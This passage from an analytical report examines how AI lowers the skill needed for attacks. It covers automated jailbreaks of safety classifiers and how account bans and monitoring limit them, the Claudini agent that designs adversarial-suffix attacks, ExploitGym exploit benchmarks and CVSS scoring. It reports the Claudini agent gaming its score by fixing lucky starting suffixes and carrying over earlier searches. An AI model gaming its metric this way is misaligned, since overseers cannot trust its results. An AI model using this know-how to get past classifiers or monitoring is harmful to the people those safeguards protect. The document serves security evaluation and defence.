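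Red-teaming hours also don't measure how useful the jailbroken model is. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions with two jailbreaks. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. An attacker might sensibly spend twice as long looking for a jailbreak that reduces accuracy less.

### An automated attack for a few hundred dollars

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported a fully automated attack that succeeded against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, using a few hundred dollars' worth of queries for each. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met its bounty programme's standard for a universal jailbreak.

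The $330 that UK AISI spent on queries to Anthropic's system covers only the running of a finished program, which UK AISI spent months developing. Comparing that sum with 3,700 hours of human effort therefore exaggerates how far the cost of an attack has fallen. If development took three specialists four months at $15,000 per person per month (invented figures), it cost $180,000, over 500 times as much as the queries.

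Other attackers can't just reuse the finished program, because UK AISI withheld the code and some details of the method. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with UK AISI's help. ENISA would class this as expert work. UK AISI also notes that Anthropic designed the classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with smaller budgets, and the experiment didn't show that such attackers could now get through.

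For UK AISI itself, automated queries replaced some of the human work. Participants in Anthropic's bounty made about 174,000 attempts for every universal jailbreak they found in the first version of the classifiers. The program used about 660,000 queries for its attack, at about a twentieth of a cent each. The comparison is rough because the questions, and perhaps the classifiers, differed.

An ordinary customer probably couldn't make that many attempts. The program triggered many flags, and UK AISI ran it on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. UK AISI expects that repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on a standard account. Suppose that half of the 660,000 queries raise a flag and that the company closes an account after 100 flags. The attacker would use up 3,300 accounts, which at $10 each would cost $33,000, a hundred times as much as the queries. Strict identity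 checks could raise the price further or make the attack impractical.

Detection can limit an automated attack even when the attacker's lack of skill doesn't, but only if the company looks for patterns across many conversations and acts on them. UK AISI recommends this kind of monitoring because better classifiers alone may not stop the attack. OpenAI's measures for GPT-5.5 include reviewing accounts that reach a certain level of cyber risk and then restricting, suspending or banning them. None of this helps with open models, which people can run unmonitored on their own computers.

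Bans also hinder the search for a jailbreak more than the use of a finished one. UK AISI's jailbreaks worked on harmful questions that were not used in the search, so someone who obtained a finished jailbreak would need only a few queries and might never be noticed. The company's best chance is to notice the large number of flags during the search, or to find and block the jailbreak soon afterwards.

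Money and queries have therefore replaced expertise mainly for attackers who already have a working program and can avoid being banned. If somebody published such a program, a proficient person could probably run it, and detection would become the main obstacle. Until then, most attackers would still need an expert to build one.

The think tank CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) goes further and credits the method with "a new era of easier jailbreak discovery". Its evidence is the six hours for GPT-5.5 and a similar result for Claude Fable 5, where UK AISI needed hours to find a jailbreak for single exchanges and days to extend it to longer agent tasks. These times don't establish that discovery has become easier. In its account of the GPT-5.5 test, OpenAI doesn't mention which method the experts used. Six hours is also close to the seven hours in the earlier comparison, although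 that comparison involved a different model and biological rather than cyber requests.

Red-teaming hours would be more informative if evaluators also published the number of queries and flags, the automated tools that the experts used, and whether bans were in force. An attack that takes six hours and raises 20 flags is a serious threat from an ordinary account, but if it raises 100,000 flags, the attacker may lose access before finding anything.

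## A coding agent that invents attack algorithms

UK AISI's specialists spent months building the program that got past Anthropic's classifiers, and running it afterwards was the easy part. Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), in *Claudini*, tested whether a coding agent can do some of the building. Their agent doesn't write jailbreaks. It writes the algorithms that search for them, as Zou and colleagues did when they designed GCG, and its best algorithms beat more than 30 that people had published. (Panfilov also led the 2025 study of the capability gap between attackers and targets.)

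### The research loop

The set-up follows autoresearch, a project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. An agent edits a program, runs an experiment, and uses the result to decide what to change next. For most of their experiments, Panfilov and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. They gave it working code for 33 attack methods from 2019 to 2026, their scores, and a script for scoring new ones.

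In each round, the agent reads the existing code and results, writes a new variant, tests it on a graphics processor, and logs what it tried and what to try next. A command then starts another round. The loop can run without people, although the researchers could step in if the agent got stuck or gamed its score.

The score is the loss that GCG minimizes, which measures how improbable the attacker's desired output is. Every method gets the same suffix length and the same number of arithmetic operations, so a method can't score better just by searching for longer.

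### Two versions of the results

The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that checks whether a message complies with a given safety policy. The attack adds a 30-token suffix to a harmful request so that the model skips its reasoning and labels the request safe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single request with a small computing budget. The team then tested them on 40 other requests, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, using 300 times as much computing per attack.

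In the first version of *Claudini*, from March 2026, Panfilov and colleagues reported success on up to 40% of these requests, compared with at most 10% for existing methods. The revised abstract reports up to 80%, compared with less than 50% for existing methods. The results on a second target, Meta-SecAlign-70B, also changed.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard model, best existing method | at most 10% | 47.5% |
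| Safeguard model, best agent-written method | 40% | 80% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B, best existing method | 56% | 82% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B, best agent-written method | 100% | 100% |

On the safeguard model, the agent's lead shrank from at least fourfold to less than twofold, although it stayed at 30 percentage points or more. Panfilov and colleagues don't explain why the existing methods now do much better. The test probably changed, because one of the agent's algorithms has a success rate of 75% in the revised results but still 40% in an appendix. The rise from 40% to 80% is therefore no evidence that the agent became twice as good at designing attacks. The fairest comparison is within the revised version, where the best agent-written method succeeded on 32 of the 40 requests and the best existing method on 19.

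The team repeated the experiment with a second agent that couldn't see the first one's work. The two agents produced very different algorithms, with success rates of 75% and 80%, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky run. Both rates are probably a little high, because the team picked each run's best algorithm by its success on the same 40 requests.

These rates also measure only whether the safeguard blocks a request. An attacker who gets past the safeguard still needs a useful answer from the model behind it.

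### From random tokens to Meta-SecAlign-70B

In the other experiment, the agent worked on an artificial task, writing algorithms to find 15 tokens that made a model output ten randomly chosen ones. A random sequence has no meaning to exploit, so an algorithm can do well only by searching better. The agent ran 19 experiments on Qwen-2.5-7B, 44 on Llama-2-7B and 37 on Gemma-7B, three small open models. The researchers moved it to the next model whenever progress stalled.

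They then tried the finished algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger, injection-resistant version of Llama. Each of the 50 tests combined a user's request with a document containing an injected instruction and a suffix. The attack succeeded if the model output one particular word. The agent's best algorithm succeeded in all 50 tests, while the best existing method, after tuning, succeeded in 41.

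The agent had never worked on this model or this task, but its algorithm still had to search for a new suffix for each test. The search used Meta-SecAlign's gradients, which an attacker can't access in a closed model.

The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. Getting a model to print a word is easier than getting an agent to send someone's files to a stranger. The algorithms also worked directly on tokens, and some of the suffixes may turn into different tokens when converted to text and back. An attacker who can only plant text on a web page might not be able to use those suffixes.

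### New ideas, combinations and tuning

Part of the agent's advantage could have come from better settings, such as the number of candidates an algorithm tries at each step. To check this, Panfilov and colleagues ran Optuna, a standard tuning program, on 25 of the existing methods, with 100 trials each. The table shows the average loss (lower is better) on random sequences not used in development.

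| | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| Best existing method on average | 4.05 | 3.41 | 4.38 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
| Best after tuning with Optuna | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| Agent's version 82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

The agent lowered the best average loss from 3.23 to 1.85, a drop of 1.38. Ordinary tuning with Optuna achieves 0.72 of this, slightly more than half. The other 0.66 comes from everything else the agent did, including its own tuning. This split is rough because Optuna tuned the methods only on Qwen while the agent worked on three models, and because the same drop in loss doesn't always produce the same gain in successful attacks.

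The averages also don't show that version 82 did worse than plain GCG on Llama-2-7B, although the agent had spent more experiments on that model than on any other. The paper's claim of a tenfold lower loss than Optuna comes from the development run. On new sequences, the loss was about eight times lower than Optuna's on Qwen but only 26% lower on average across the five models.

In the first run on the safeguard model, most of the drop in training loss came from merging two published methods and adjusting the settings. This brought the loss down to 1.84, from 4.19 for the best single published method the agent tried. Gradually changing how randomly the algorithm picks tokens, along with 26 more rounds of adjustment, brought it to 1.19. The agent then had its own idea of changing two tokens at a time for most of the search and one at a time near the end. The training loss stayed almost the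 same, at 1.20, but the version that included this idea had the run's highest success rate on new requests.

In the second run, the agent added a routine that scrambles part of the best suffix and searches again from there, which helps the algorithm escape dead ends. The routine was new to this family of attacks but well known in other optimization problems. One of the algorithms that scored 100% on Meta-SecAlign-70B only combined and retuned two published techniques. An agent running a different model, Kimi K2.6, independently found the same combination.

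Panfilov and colleagues also reran the random-token task on Qwen with GCG as the only starting method. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. GPT-5.5 reached 6.03, compared with 1.06 with the full library. Both agents had internet access. Opus used it to find another published method and download a small model to run it with, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings.

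Even a mediocre published attack that nobody would choose to run can therefore now be useful, because an agent can reuse part of it in a better one. Under ENISA's definitions, building an attack from a paper takes an expert, but an agent that already has working code for 33 papers can start combining their methods immediately.

The shortage of new ideas may not last. The researchers suspect that their set-up caused some of it, because the agent had to run a complete attack to test each idea, whereas a person would try out half-formed ones. Newer models have also contributed to more mathematical attack research. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes researchers using Claude Mythos Preview to find improved attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack currently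 affects systems in use.

### Gaming the score

The first run on the safeguard model produced 189 versions, and in about 90 of them the agent was exploiting the scoring rules. A search starts from a random suffix, and some suffixes lead to better results than others. The agent tried many, fixed the luckiest one in its code, and tuned the algorithm around it, which cut the training loss from 1.19 to 0.60. Later it started each search from the suffix the previous search had ended with. This got around the computing limit, because each new version continued from where the earlier ones had stopped, and the loss fell to 0.03.

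Neither trick makes an algorithm better at attacking a new request. Panfilov and colleagues labelled these versions reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the intended task, and excluded them when naming the run's best method. A user who chose only by lowest loss would have picked one of them.

Even scores obtained without cheating could be misleading on this task. The best existing method reached a loss of 0.02 on the development request, lower than the 0.13 of the agent's best algorithm. On the test requests, the existing method's loss was 0.91, compared with 0.23 for the agent's algorithm. Anyone running such a loop therefore needs test cases that the agent can't see.

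Other teams have automated some of this checking. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loop against commercial coding agents without access to the models' internals. A separate critic audited the research every ten rounds for reward hacking and other faults. Removing the critic barely changed the success rate during development but lowered it by almost 18 percentage points on new cases.

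### What people still supplied

People chose the target and the goal, provided the graphics processors and the target's parameters, wrote the scoring script, set aside the test cases and decided when the agent should change models. They also adapted the 33 existing methods so that the agent could run and compare them. They removed jailbreak-specific parts from several methods, so a poor score on random tokens doesn't mean that a method is weak in practice.

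The score was probably the most helpful of these contributions. It is a loss that a computer can calculate without asking anyone whether an answer is harmful, so there is no judge to fool. The loss also shows progress long before an attack works. A change that lowers it from 4 to 3 registers as an improvement even if the model still refuses every request, whereas a record of only successes and failures would not distinguish the two versions.

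Jailbreaks in ordinary language lack such a convenient measure. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent rewrites a program that generates jailbreaks, a fixed script scores the new version, and the agent keeps or reverts the edit based on the score. The score depends on three judge models, and an agent can learn to exploit their mistakes.

Agents also do better under tidy conditions. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) had agents attack published defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. An agent with a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Those agents are now old, but the gap suggests that *Claudini*'s agent benefited from starting with well-organized code and a single number to improve.

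### Building a tool instead of running one

Someone who can only run GCG as published cannot get past a defence that stops it. With a research loop, they can have an agent adapt the attack, as long as they have the target's parameters. Automation then reduces the effort of finding an attack as well as the effort of using it, because the agent can rework a complex attack for a new target, a task ENISA reserves for experts.

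The loop is cheap to run. With GPT-5.5, an experiment took 19 minutes on average, so 100 of them take about 32 hours. Each run used five A100 graphics processors, which would cost about $320 for that time at an assumed $2 per processor-hour, plus $20 to $200 for a coding subscription. This excludes the researchers' work on the library and the scoring, but they have published their code, the agent's instructions and the new attacks. A proficient person could probably start the loop, but it takes more understanding to notice that half the results are worthless or to design a fair test for a different kind of target.

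Panfilov and colleagues argue that every new defence should at least withstand this kind of automated research. Several of them applied this standard to their own defence in *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The defence limits how strongly parts of a model attend to untrusted text, so that the model can read a web page without obeying instructions in it. To test it, the team had GPT-5.6 Sol spend 50 rounds adapting a *Claudini* attack to it.

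The adapted attack still worked, but it needed about three times as much computing to succeed in half the cases. On AgentDojo, it took about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, compared with 2.2 × 10¹⁶ for the same model without the defence. An A100 running at 40% of its top speed would need about eight minutes instead of three. For an attacker who has the parameters, the defence adds a few minutes of computing, and the attack requires no extra skill once someone shares the adapted algorithm.

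The defence did much better against attackers without access to the model's parameters. Shilov and colleagues trained attacker models that saw only whether their injections worked. The best of these succeeded in 97% of cases against the undefended model and 10% against the defended one. The attacker trained directly on the defended model reached only 3%, probably because it succeeded too rarely to learn much. An attacker with a better training signal might therefore do considerably better than 10%.

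## AI-written exploits for software flaws

The agent in *Claudini* had a single number to improve. Attackers of ordinary software rarely have such a measure, because most unfinished exploits just crash the program. Writing exploits has remained a specialist skill, but by May 2026 the best AI model could write working exploits for about one in six of nearly 900 real flaws, at least when someone else had already found the flaw and the usual protections were off. The attackers who used AI in autumn 2026 seem to have seldom needed this ability, since they mostly broke in through known weaknesses that their victims had not fixed.

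### From a flaw to a working attack

An attack on software can involve up to five steps, which call for different skills:

1. Finding the flaw. The attacker reads the source code, or reconstructs the program's logic if the source is secret. Fuzzers, which feed a program malformed inputs until it crashes, automated much of this long before language models.
2. Triggering it. The attacker needs an input that reliably reaches the flaw. A fuzzer supplies one along with the crash, but someone who spots a mistake in the code has to work out how to reach it from outside.
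3. Exploiting it. A crash alone gains the attacker little. They might start with the ability to overwrite a few bytes, use it to read and write memory elsewhere, and finally run their own commands. This takes detailed knowledge of how the program arranges its memory while it runs, which few programmers ever need.
4. Getting past built-in protections. Operating systems load code and data at random addresses, compilers add secret values that reveal an overwrite, and browsers confine risky code to a sandbox. Each may require another trick or another flaw.
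5. Operating on a live target. The attacker has to find a machine with the vulnerable version, avoid crashing it, locate something worth stealing and get out unnoticed. This is closer to system administration than to exploit writing.

Many attacks skip the middle steps, because a stolen password or an unprotected interface lets the attacker in without an exploit.

Tools had already made some parts of exploitation easier. Public frameworks such as Metasploit, first released in 2003, let people run ready-made exploits. Comparing a program before and after an update shows what changed and therefore where the old version is vulnerable. Researchers also built programs that generated exploits automatically, but these often worked only for certain kinds of flaw or with some protections turned off, as Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) explain in *ExploitGym*.

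### ExploitGym

ExploitGym is a benchmark for exploiting software flaws, with protections that can be turned on or off. Academic researchers designed it, and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback and helped with some of the experiments. Its 898 tasks come from real flaws in three kinds of software: ordinary programs such as FFmpeg and OpenSSL, the V8 engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

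The agent receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It has two hours to run unauthorized code on the target and retrieve a hidden secret. The exploit counts only if it uses the described flaw, so a judge model then checks the log.

| System | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) | Solved again with protections on |
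|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Claude Mythos Preview solved 17% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 13%. For the last column, Wang and colleagues repeated only the solved tasks, this time with standard protections switched on. Mythos Preview solved 45 of its 157 again (5% of the whole benchmark) and GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120 (2%). Some of the drop may be due to chance, because each task got only one attempt and an agent might have failed a few of them on a second try even without the protections.

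The protections hindered the weaker models most. GPT-5.5 solved about twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4 without protections and seven times as many with them, although the latter counts are small (21 and 3). The other four systems solved no tasks with protections on. A protection that completely stops this year's affordable models may therefore still fail against a better one.

In one V8 task, GPT-5.4 started from a five-line test that caused only a harmless error in the normal version of the program. It worked out how the same mistake could expose memory, extended that to reading anywhere in memory, and eventually ran a command. This work would count as expert on ENISA's scale. The same model failed when the protections were on. The V8 tasks also use the engine on its own, so breaking a complete browser would take more work.

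The totals exclude successes that used a flaw other than the assigned one. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210, including 69 and 90 such successes, respectively. Usually the agent had found a more useful flaw close to the assigned one. In a few cases, it gave up on the assigned flaw and searched the program for others. The agents may have recalled some flaws in these old versions rather than discovered them. But an attacker can use any flaw that works, and counting every success, the two systems were almost equal, at 25% and 23%.

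GPT-5.5's successful runs cost an estimated $23 each. But an attacker also pays for failed runs, and all 898 runs together cost about $31,000, or roughly $260 per working exploit. GPT-5.4 was cheaper to run but failed more often, so each working exploit cost about $420.

### What the agents got for free

People had already done the first two steps for most of the tasks. Where a flaw had no published trigger, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write one and checked it by hand. Since the model solved only 15 of the 898 tasks, triggering a flaw seems much easier for it than exploiting one.

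The instructions were short, and nobody guided the agents during the two hours. A layman could have pasted in the same text, but someone with at least proficient skill had to build a working copy of each target that the agent could attack repeatedly and reset after a crash.

Safety filters are a further obstacle. OpenAI and Anthropic had switched theirs off for these experiments, under programmes for approved security researchers. GPT-5.5 produced no exploits with OpenAI's usual filters on and ordinary prompting. In 88% of the tasks, the filters stopped it before it had used any tools. Someone without approval would need a jailbreak, such as the one UK AISI found for this model in six hours, or a model without such filters.

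### Claude Mythos Preview beyond the benchmark

ExploitGym tests Mythos Preview on flaws that people or fuzzers had found. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, reports Anthropic's claim that the model can also find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working exploits. It adds that the model has found thousands of serious flaws. The number of working exploits may be smaller, because the model failed to exploit most of the flaws it was given in ExploitGym, though some of those may not be exploitable by anyone.

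UK AISI tested the later steps on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. "The Last Ones" is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to break. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models reliably, but they show that both can sometimes complete a long attack.

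If the 32 steps were independent and the agent had one try at each, it would need to succeed at each step 98.4% of the time to have a 60% chance of finishing, because 0.984³² ≈ 0.6. An agent that notices its mistakes can try again, so its success rate on a single try may be lower.

### Attacks in 2026

Tests like these start with a willing evaluator and a prepared target, but criminals have to manage the whole attack themselves, and it can fail at any stage. In May, Google described the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working exploit for a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. SiliconANGLE reported in *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) that the exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool and that the group planned to use it on many targets. Errors in the group's implementation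 probably spoiled the plan.

#### The South Korean banks

A series of attacks on South Korean banks came to light on 30 September. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reports that by mid-October the country's financial regulator had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records. The regulator still described the use of AI agents as suspected.

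The suspicion rests on traces of ARTEX, a Chinese-developed program that uses a language model to probe a network for weaknesses. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) explains that hackers used to test the defences, find the gaps and plan a route through them by hand. ARTEX can automate much of this. In *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike tied servers to the campaign and concluded that the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money.

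Nobody has established how skilled the attacker was, or whether there was only one. The best clue is a report in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) that someone using the attacker's coding assistant asked it to write a résumé for a 26-year-old security researcher with a background at South China University of Technology. If the details are genuine, the suspect had relevant training. But they could be invented, and the same person had first entered a birth date that would make them 19 this year.

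South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, went further and said that AI now lets people hack easily without specialized skills, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). He may be right in general, but the bank attacks can't confirm it while the attacker is unknown. The banks may also have been easy targets. The regulator found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms it reviewed, and its chairman admitted that the response had been inadequate even in some very basic areas.

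#### Google's patch-to-exploit system

In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a system that uses software updates to develop and launch attacks without a person directing the steps. The system, which Google named exploit_agent, constantly compares widely used software before and after each patch, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). It infers which flaw the patch fixed, writes an exploit and runs it against unpatched computers.

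Attackers who compare a patched program with its earlier version don't have to find a flaw themselves, because the software's maker has already found it, but they still have to exploit it before most users update. Patch comparison has always given attackers this chance, but a person had to understand each patch and write each exploit in that time.

Google's analysts believe this was the first attack that AI ran from beginning to end. They found stolen data on the attackers' server and evidence that the attackers were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not say how many break-ins succeeded, as Matthews (2026) notes in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, so outsiders cannot judge how reliable the system was.

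Google didn't name a group or say how skilled the operators were. It based its claim that they speak Russian on comments in the code. One was an instruction to enter access keys in a settings file and not in a chat. Perhaps the developer expected other people to run the system, or perhaps an AI assistant wrote the comment for the developer. Either way, connecting several agents and models into a system that could attack live websites probably took considerable skill, even with an assistant's help. Someone who received the finished system might need much less skill to use it.

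#### The British warning

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) warns that criminals now carry out attacks with what the agency calls agentic offensive frameworks, which are programs such as ARTEX that were designed for authorized testing. Attackers combine them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

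*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers using AI tools exploited no new weaknesses. According to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the tools gave typical attackers no capability they couldn't already get. The tools were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people working without them. They were also noisy, so defenders could detect them easily, though the NCSC expects that future versions may be quieter.

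The rise in attacks therefore doesn't show that criminals now have anything like Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits. Three weeks earlier, British officials had said companies were finding far more flaws but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. But Google counted 22 zero-days under attack in August, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of 8 per month in 2025. More zero-days would be a sign of better exploit writing, but the jump to 22 covers only one month, and the count doesn't show how many of the exploits were written by AI.

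### Do models fail where experts are slow?

If a task takes an expert longer, models also tend to fail at it more often. Researchers can summarize this as a time horizon, the length of task (in expert time) that a model completes at some fixed rate, such as half the time. A common way to describe the curve is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time an expert needs, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take an invented model with a horizon of three hours and b = 1. It would succeed on 86% of half-hour tasks, 50% of three-hour tasks and 11% of tasks that take an expert 24 hours.

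An 11% chance of success isn't much protection if another try costs a few dollars. Ten independent tries would have a 69% chance of at least one success. Tries at the same task are seldom independent, because whatever made the model fail once may make it fail every time, but an attacker with many possible targets can move on to the next. A skill rating based on how long an expert needs for one target is therefore of little use in judging the threat from that attacker.

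UK AISI measures the difficulty of cyberattacks by how long they take human experts. *Cybersecurity Alarms Grow Louder*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports a three-hour horizon in the institute's tests, compared with the institute's forecast of one hour. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 30 minutes when it was released. These figures are for a limit of 2.5 million output tokens, and the models completed longer attacks when the limit was higher. Evaluators should therefore report the token limit along with the horizon.

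ExploitGym shows the same dependence on budget, though apparently not for every model. Given six hours per task instead of two, Opus 4.6 still made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes and stopped at around 15 exploits, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks when the time ran out.

However, ExploitGym suggests that expert time is only a rough guide to difficulty. Kernel exploits are hard for people because many processes share the same memory, the timing is unpredictable, and a crash reveals little about what went wrong. Most of the AI systems struggled with them too, and five of the seven solved at most one. But GPT-5.5 solved 22 kernel tasks to Mythos Preview's 12, although it did worse on everything else. Difficulty does not appear to be a single scale, since 29 of GPT-5.5's 120 successes were on tasks that Mythos Preview, the stronger system overall, had failed. Luck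 explains some of these, because each system had only one attempt. An attacker could still benefit from running both systems, and all the experiments together, including the six-hour runs, solved 239 tasks.

ExploitGym has no data on how long its tasks take experts, so it can't show how closely these results follow the tasks' difficulty for humans. It also doesn't have a known exploit for every flaw, so a task that all the agents fail may be too hard for them or impossible.

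Expertise-based estimates of difficulty seem to go most wrong on jobs that take people a long time because they are tedious. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten key or an unprotected interface, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an agent can find in minutes. No step of that search takes much skill, but a person has to check thousands of places, gets bored and misses things. Tedium may also partly explain a Stanford result, described in a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, in which an AI agent outperformed most human professionals at certain kinds of authorized attacks on working company networks.

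Evaluators who estimate difficulty from expert time should therefore consider what kind of work takes up that time. A task that takes an expert three days is probably little obstacle to an agent if it consists of checking every server in a company, but a kernel exploit that takes as long is still an obstacle, at least for most of the models in ExploitGym. ENISA's method gives points for elapsed time without distinguishing between these kinds of work.

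### Novices with new abilities, experts with more time

A rise in attacks could mean that unskilled people can now do what only experts could, or that experts have become faster. Suppose an experienced attacker needs 40 hours to attack a company by hand and one hour with an agent. That attacker can now attack 40 companies in the time one used to take. Forty beginners who each managed to attack one company would leave about the same evidence, and victims who only count incidents couldn't tell the difference.

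There is better evidence that AI tools make experts faster. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes an espionage group that targeted several high-value organisations with ARTEX, the tool used by the attacker of the Korean banks. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use ARTEX. Established espionage groups could presumably break into networks without it, so the tool mainly saves them labour. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, likewise says that attackers mostly still go after known, unfixed problems, but with much greater speed and scale.

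The evidence that AI helps novices exploit software flaws consists mainly of warnings. Google expects AI to make attacks more accessible to criminals with little technical expertise, and the Korean president thinks it already has. Neither has cited a case in which investigators identified the attacker and found them to be unskilled.

An episode from October suggests that beginners may end up with faulty exploits when they rely on AI. After developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. An expert would have tested an exploit before relying on it, and a program like exploit_agent automatically tests its exploits against real targets.

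Wang and colleagues point out that a sophisticated attacker could finish a partial exploit produced by an agent, so an expert could use many of the runs that ExploitGym records as failures. Because a novice can use only complete exploits, the more relevant result for a novice with unrestricted access to Mythos Preview is the 45 exploits that got past the standard protections. Even for those, the model was given a ready-made trigger and a copy of the target to practise on.

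The skill needed to exploit a software flaw depends on which steps somebody has already completed. Exploiting a newly discovered flaw in the Linux kernel, with no public trigger and all protections on, probably still takes an expert, even with the help of a good model. Once a patch is out, a system like exploit_agent can start from it, so a skill rating from the week before may already be too high. An old weakness that ARTEX can find by itself may require only a proficient user, and the NCSC's account suggests that most of the recent attacks were like this. Evaluators should therefore record any available patch, trigger or tool next to the skill rating.

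## How software severity scores treat difficulty

A company with thousands of unpatched flaws can't look up the patches, triggers and tools for each one by hand, so most security teams start from a published severity score, usually the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS has never counted the attacker's skill, which weakens the common criticism that AI has made it obsolete by speeding up exploitation. DePinto and Wang write in *How CISA's BOD 26-04 changes vulnerability prioritization* that flaws that once took skilled hackers weeks or months to exploit now take hours or minutes. This causes a narrower problem for companies that lower a score because they know of no exploit, since exploits now appear sooner.

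### What CVSS 4.0 measures

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), now at version 4.0, sorts its metrics into four groups. Base metrics describe the flaw itself, Threat metrics describe what attackers are doing with it, and Environmental metrics describe a particular company's systems. Supplemental metrics add information but don't change the score.

Three metrics bear on difficulty:

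- Attack Complexity is High if the attacker has to defeat a protection built into the target, such as address randomization, or first obtain a secret specific to that target, such as a key. Otherwise it is Low.
- Attack Requirements is Present if success depends on conditions that nobody put there for security. The attacker may have to win a race between two processes, or sit on the network path between the victim and a server.
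- Exploit Maturity is Unreported if there is no known exploit code, tool or attack, and Proof-of-Concept if exploit code is public but nobody knows of attacks or of tools that simplify them. It is Attacked once someone has reported an attack or such a tool exists, even privately.

The first two are Base metrics and the third is the only Threat metric. None of them measures skill. FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the flaw and advanced knowledge of the target. If an exploit works every time, Attack Complexity is Low, however much its author had to know. Attack Complexity also doesn't account for how long the attack takes or how many attempts it needs. A flaw that takes an expert six weeks to work out could therefore score high for difficulty under ENISA's smartcard method and still have Low complexity in CVSS.

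People easily misread how CVSS treats difficulty. The security company CYRISMA's guide, *Understanding CVSS and What’s New in Version 4.0*, describes the exploitability metrics as showing the skill and know-how an attack needs.

Exploit Maturity comes closest to measuring skill since, according to the specification, easy-to-use code or instructions let unskilled people attack too. But it records only whether somebody has already built an exploit, not how much skill that took.

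### One flaw scored six ways

Take an invented flaw in a server program. Anyone on the internet can reach it without logging in or tricking a user, and a successful attacker gains full control of the program but nothing beyond it. No special conditions are necessary, so Attack Requirements is None. The official calculator gives these scores:

| Exploit Maturity | Attack Complexity High | Attack Complexity Low |
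|---|---|---|
| Unreported | 7.2 | 8.1 |
| Proof-of-Concept | 8.2 | 8.9 |
| Attacked | 9.2 | 9.3 |

Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as High and those from 9.0 as Critical.

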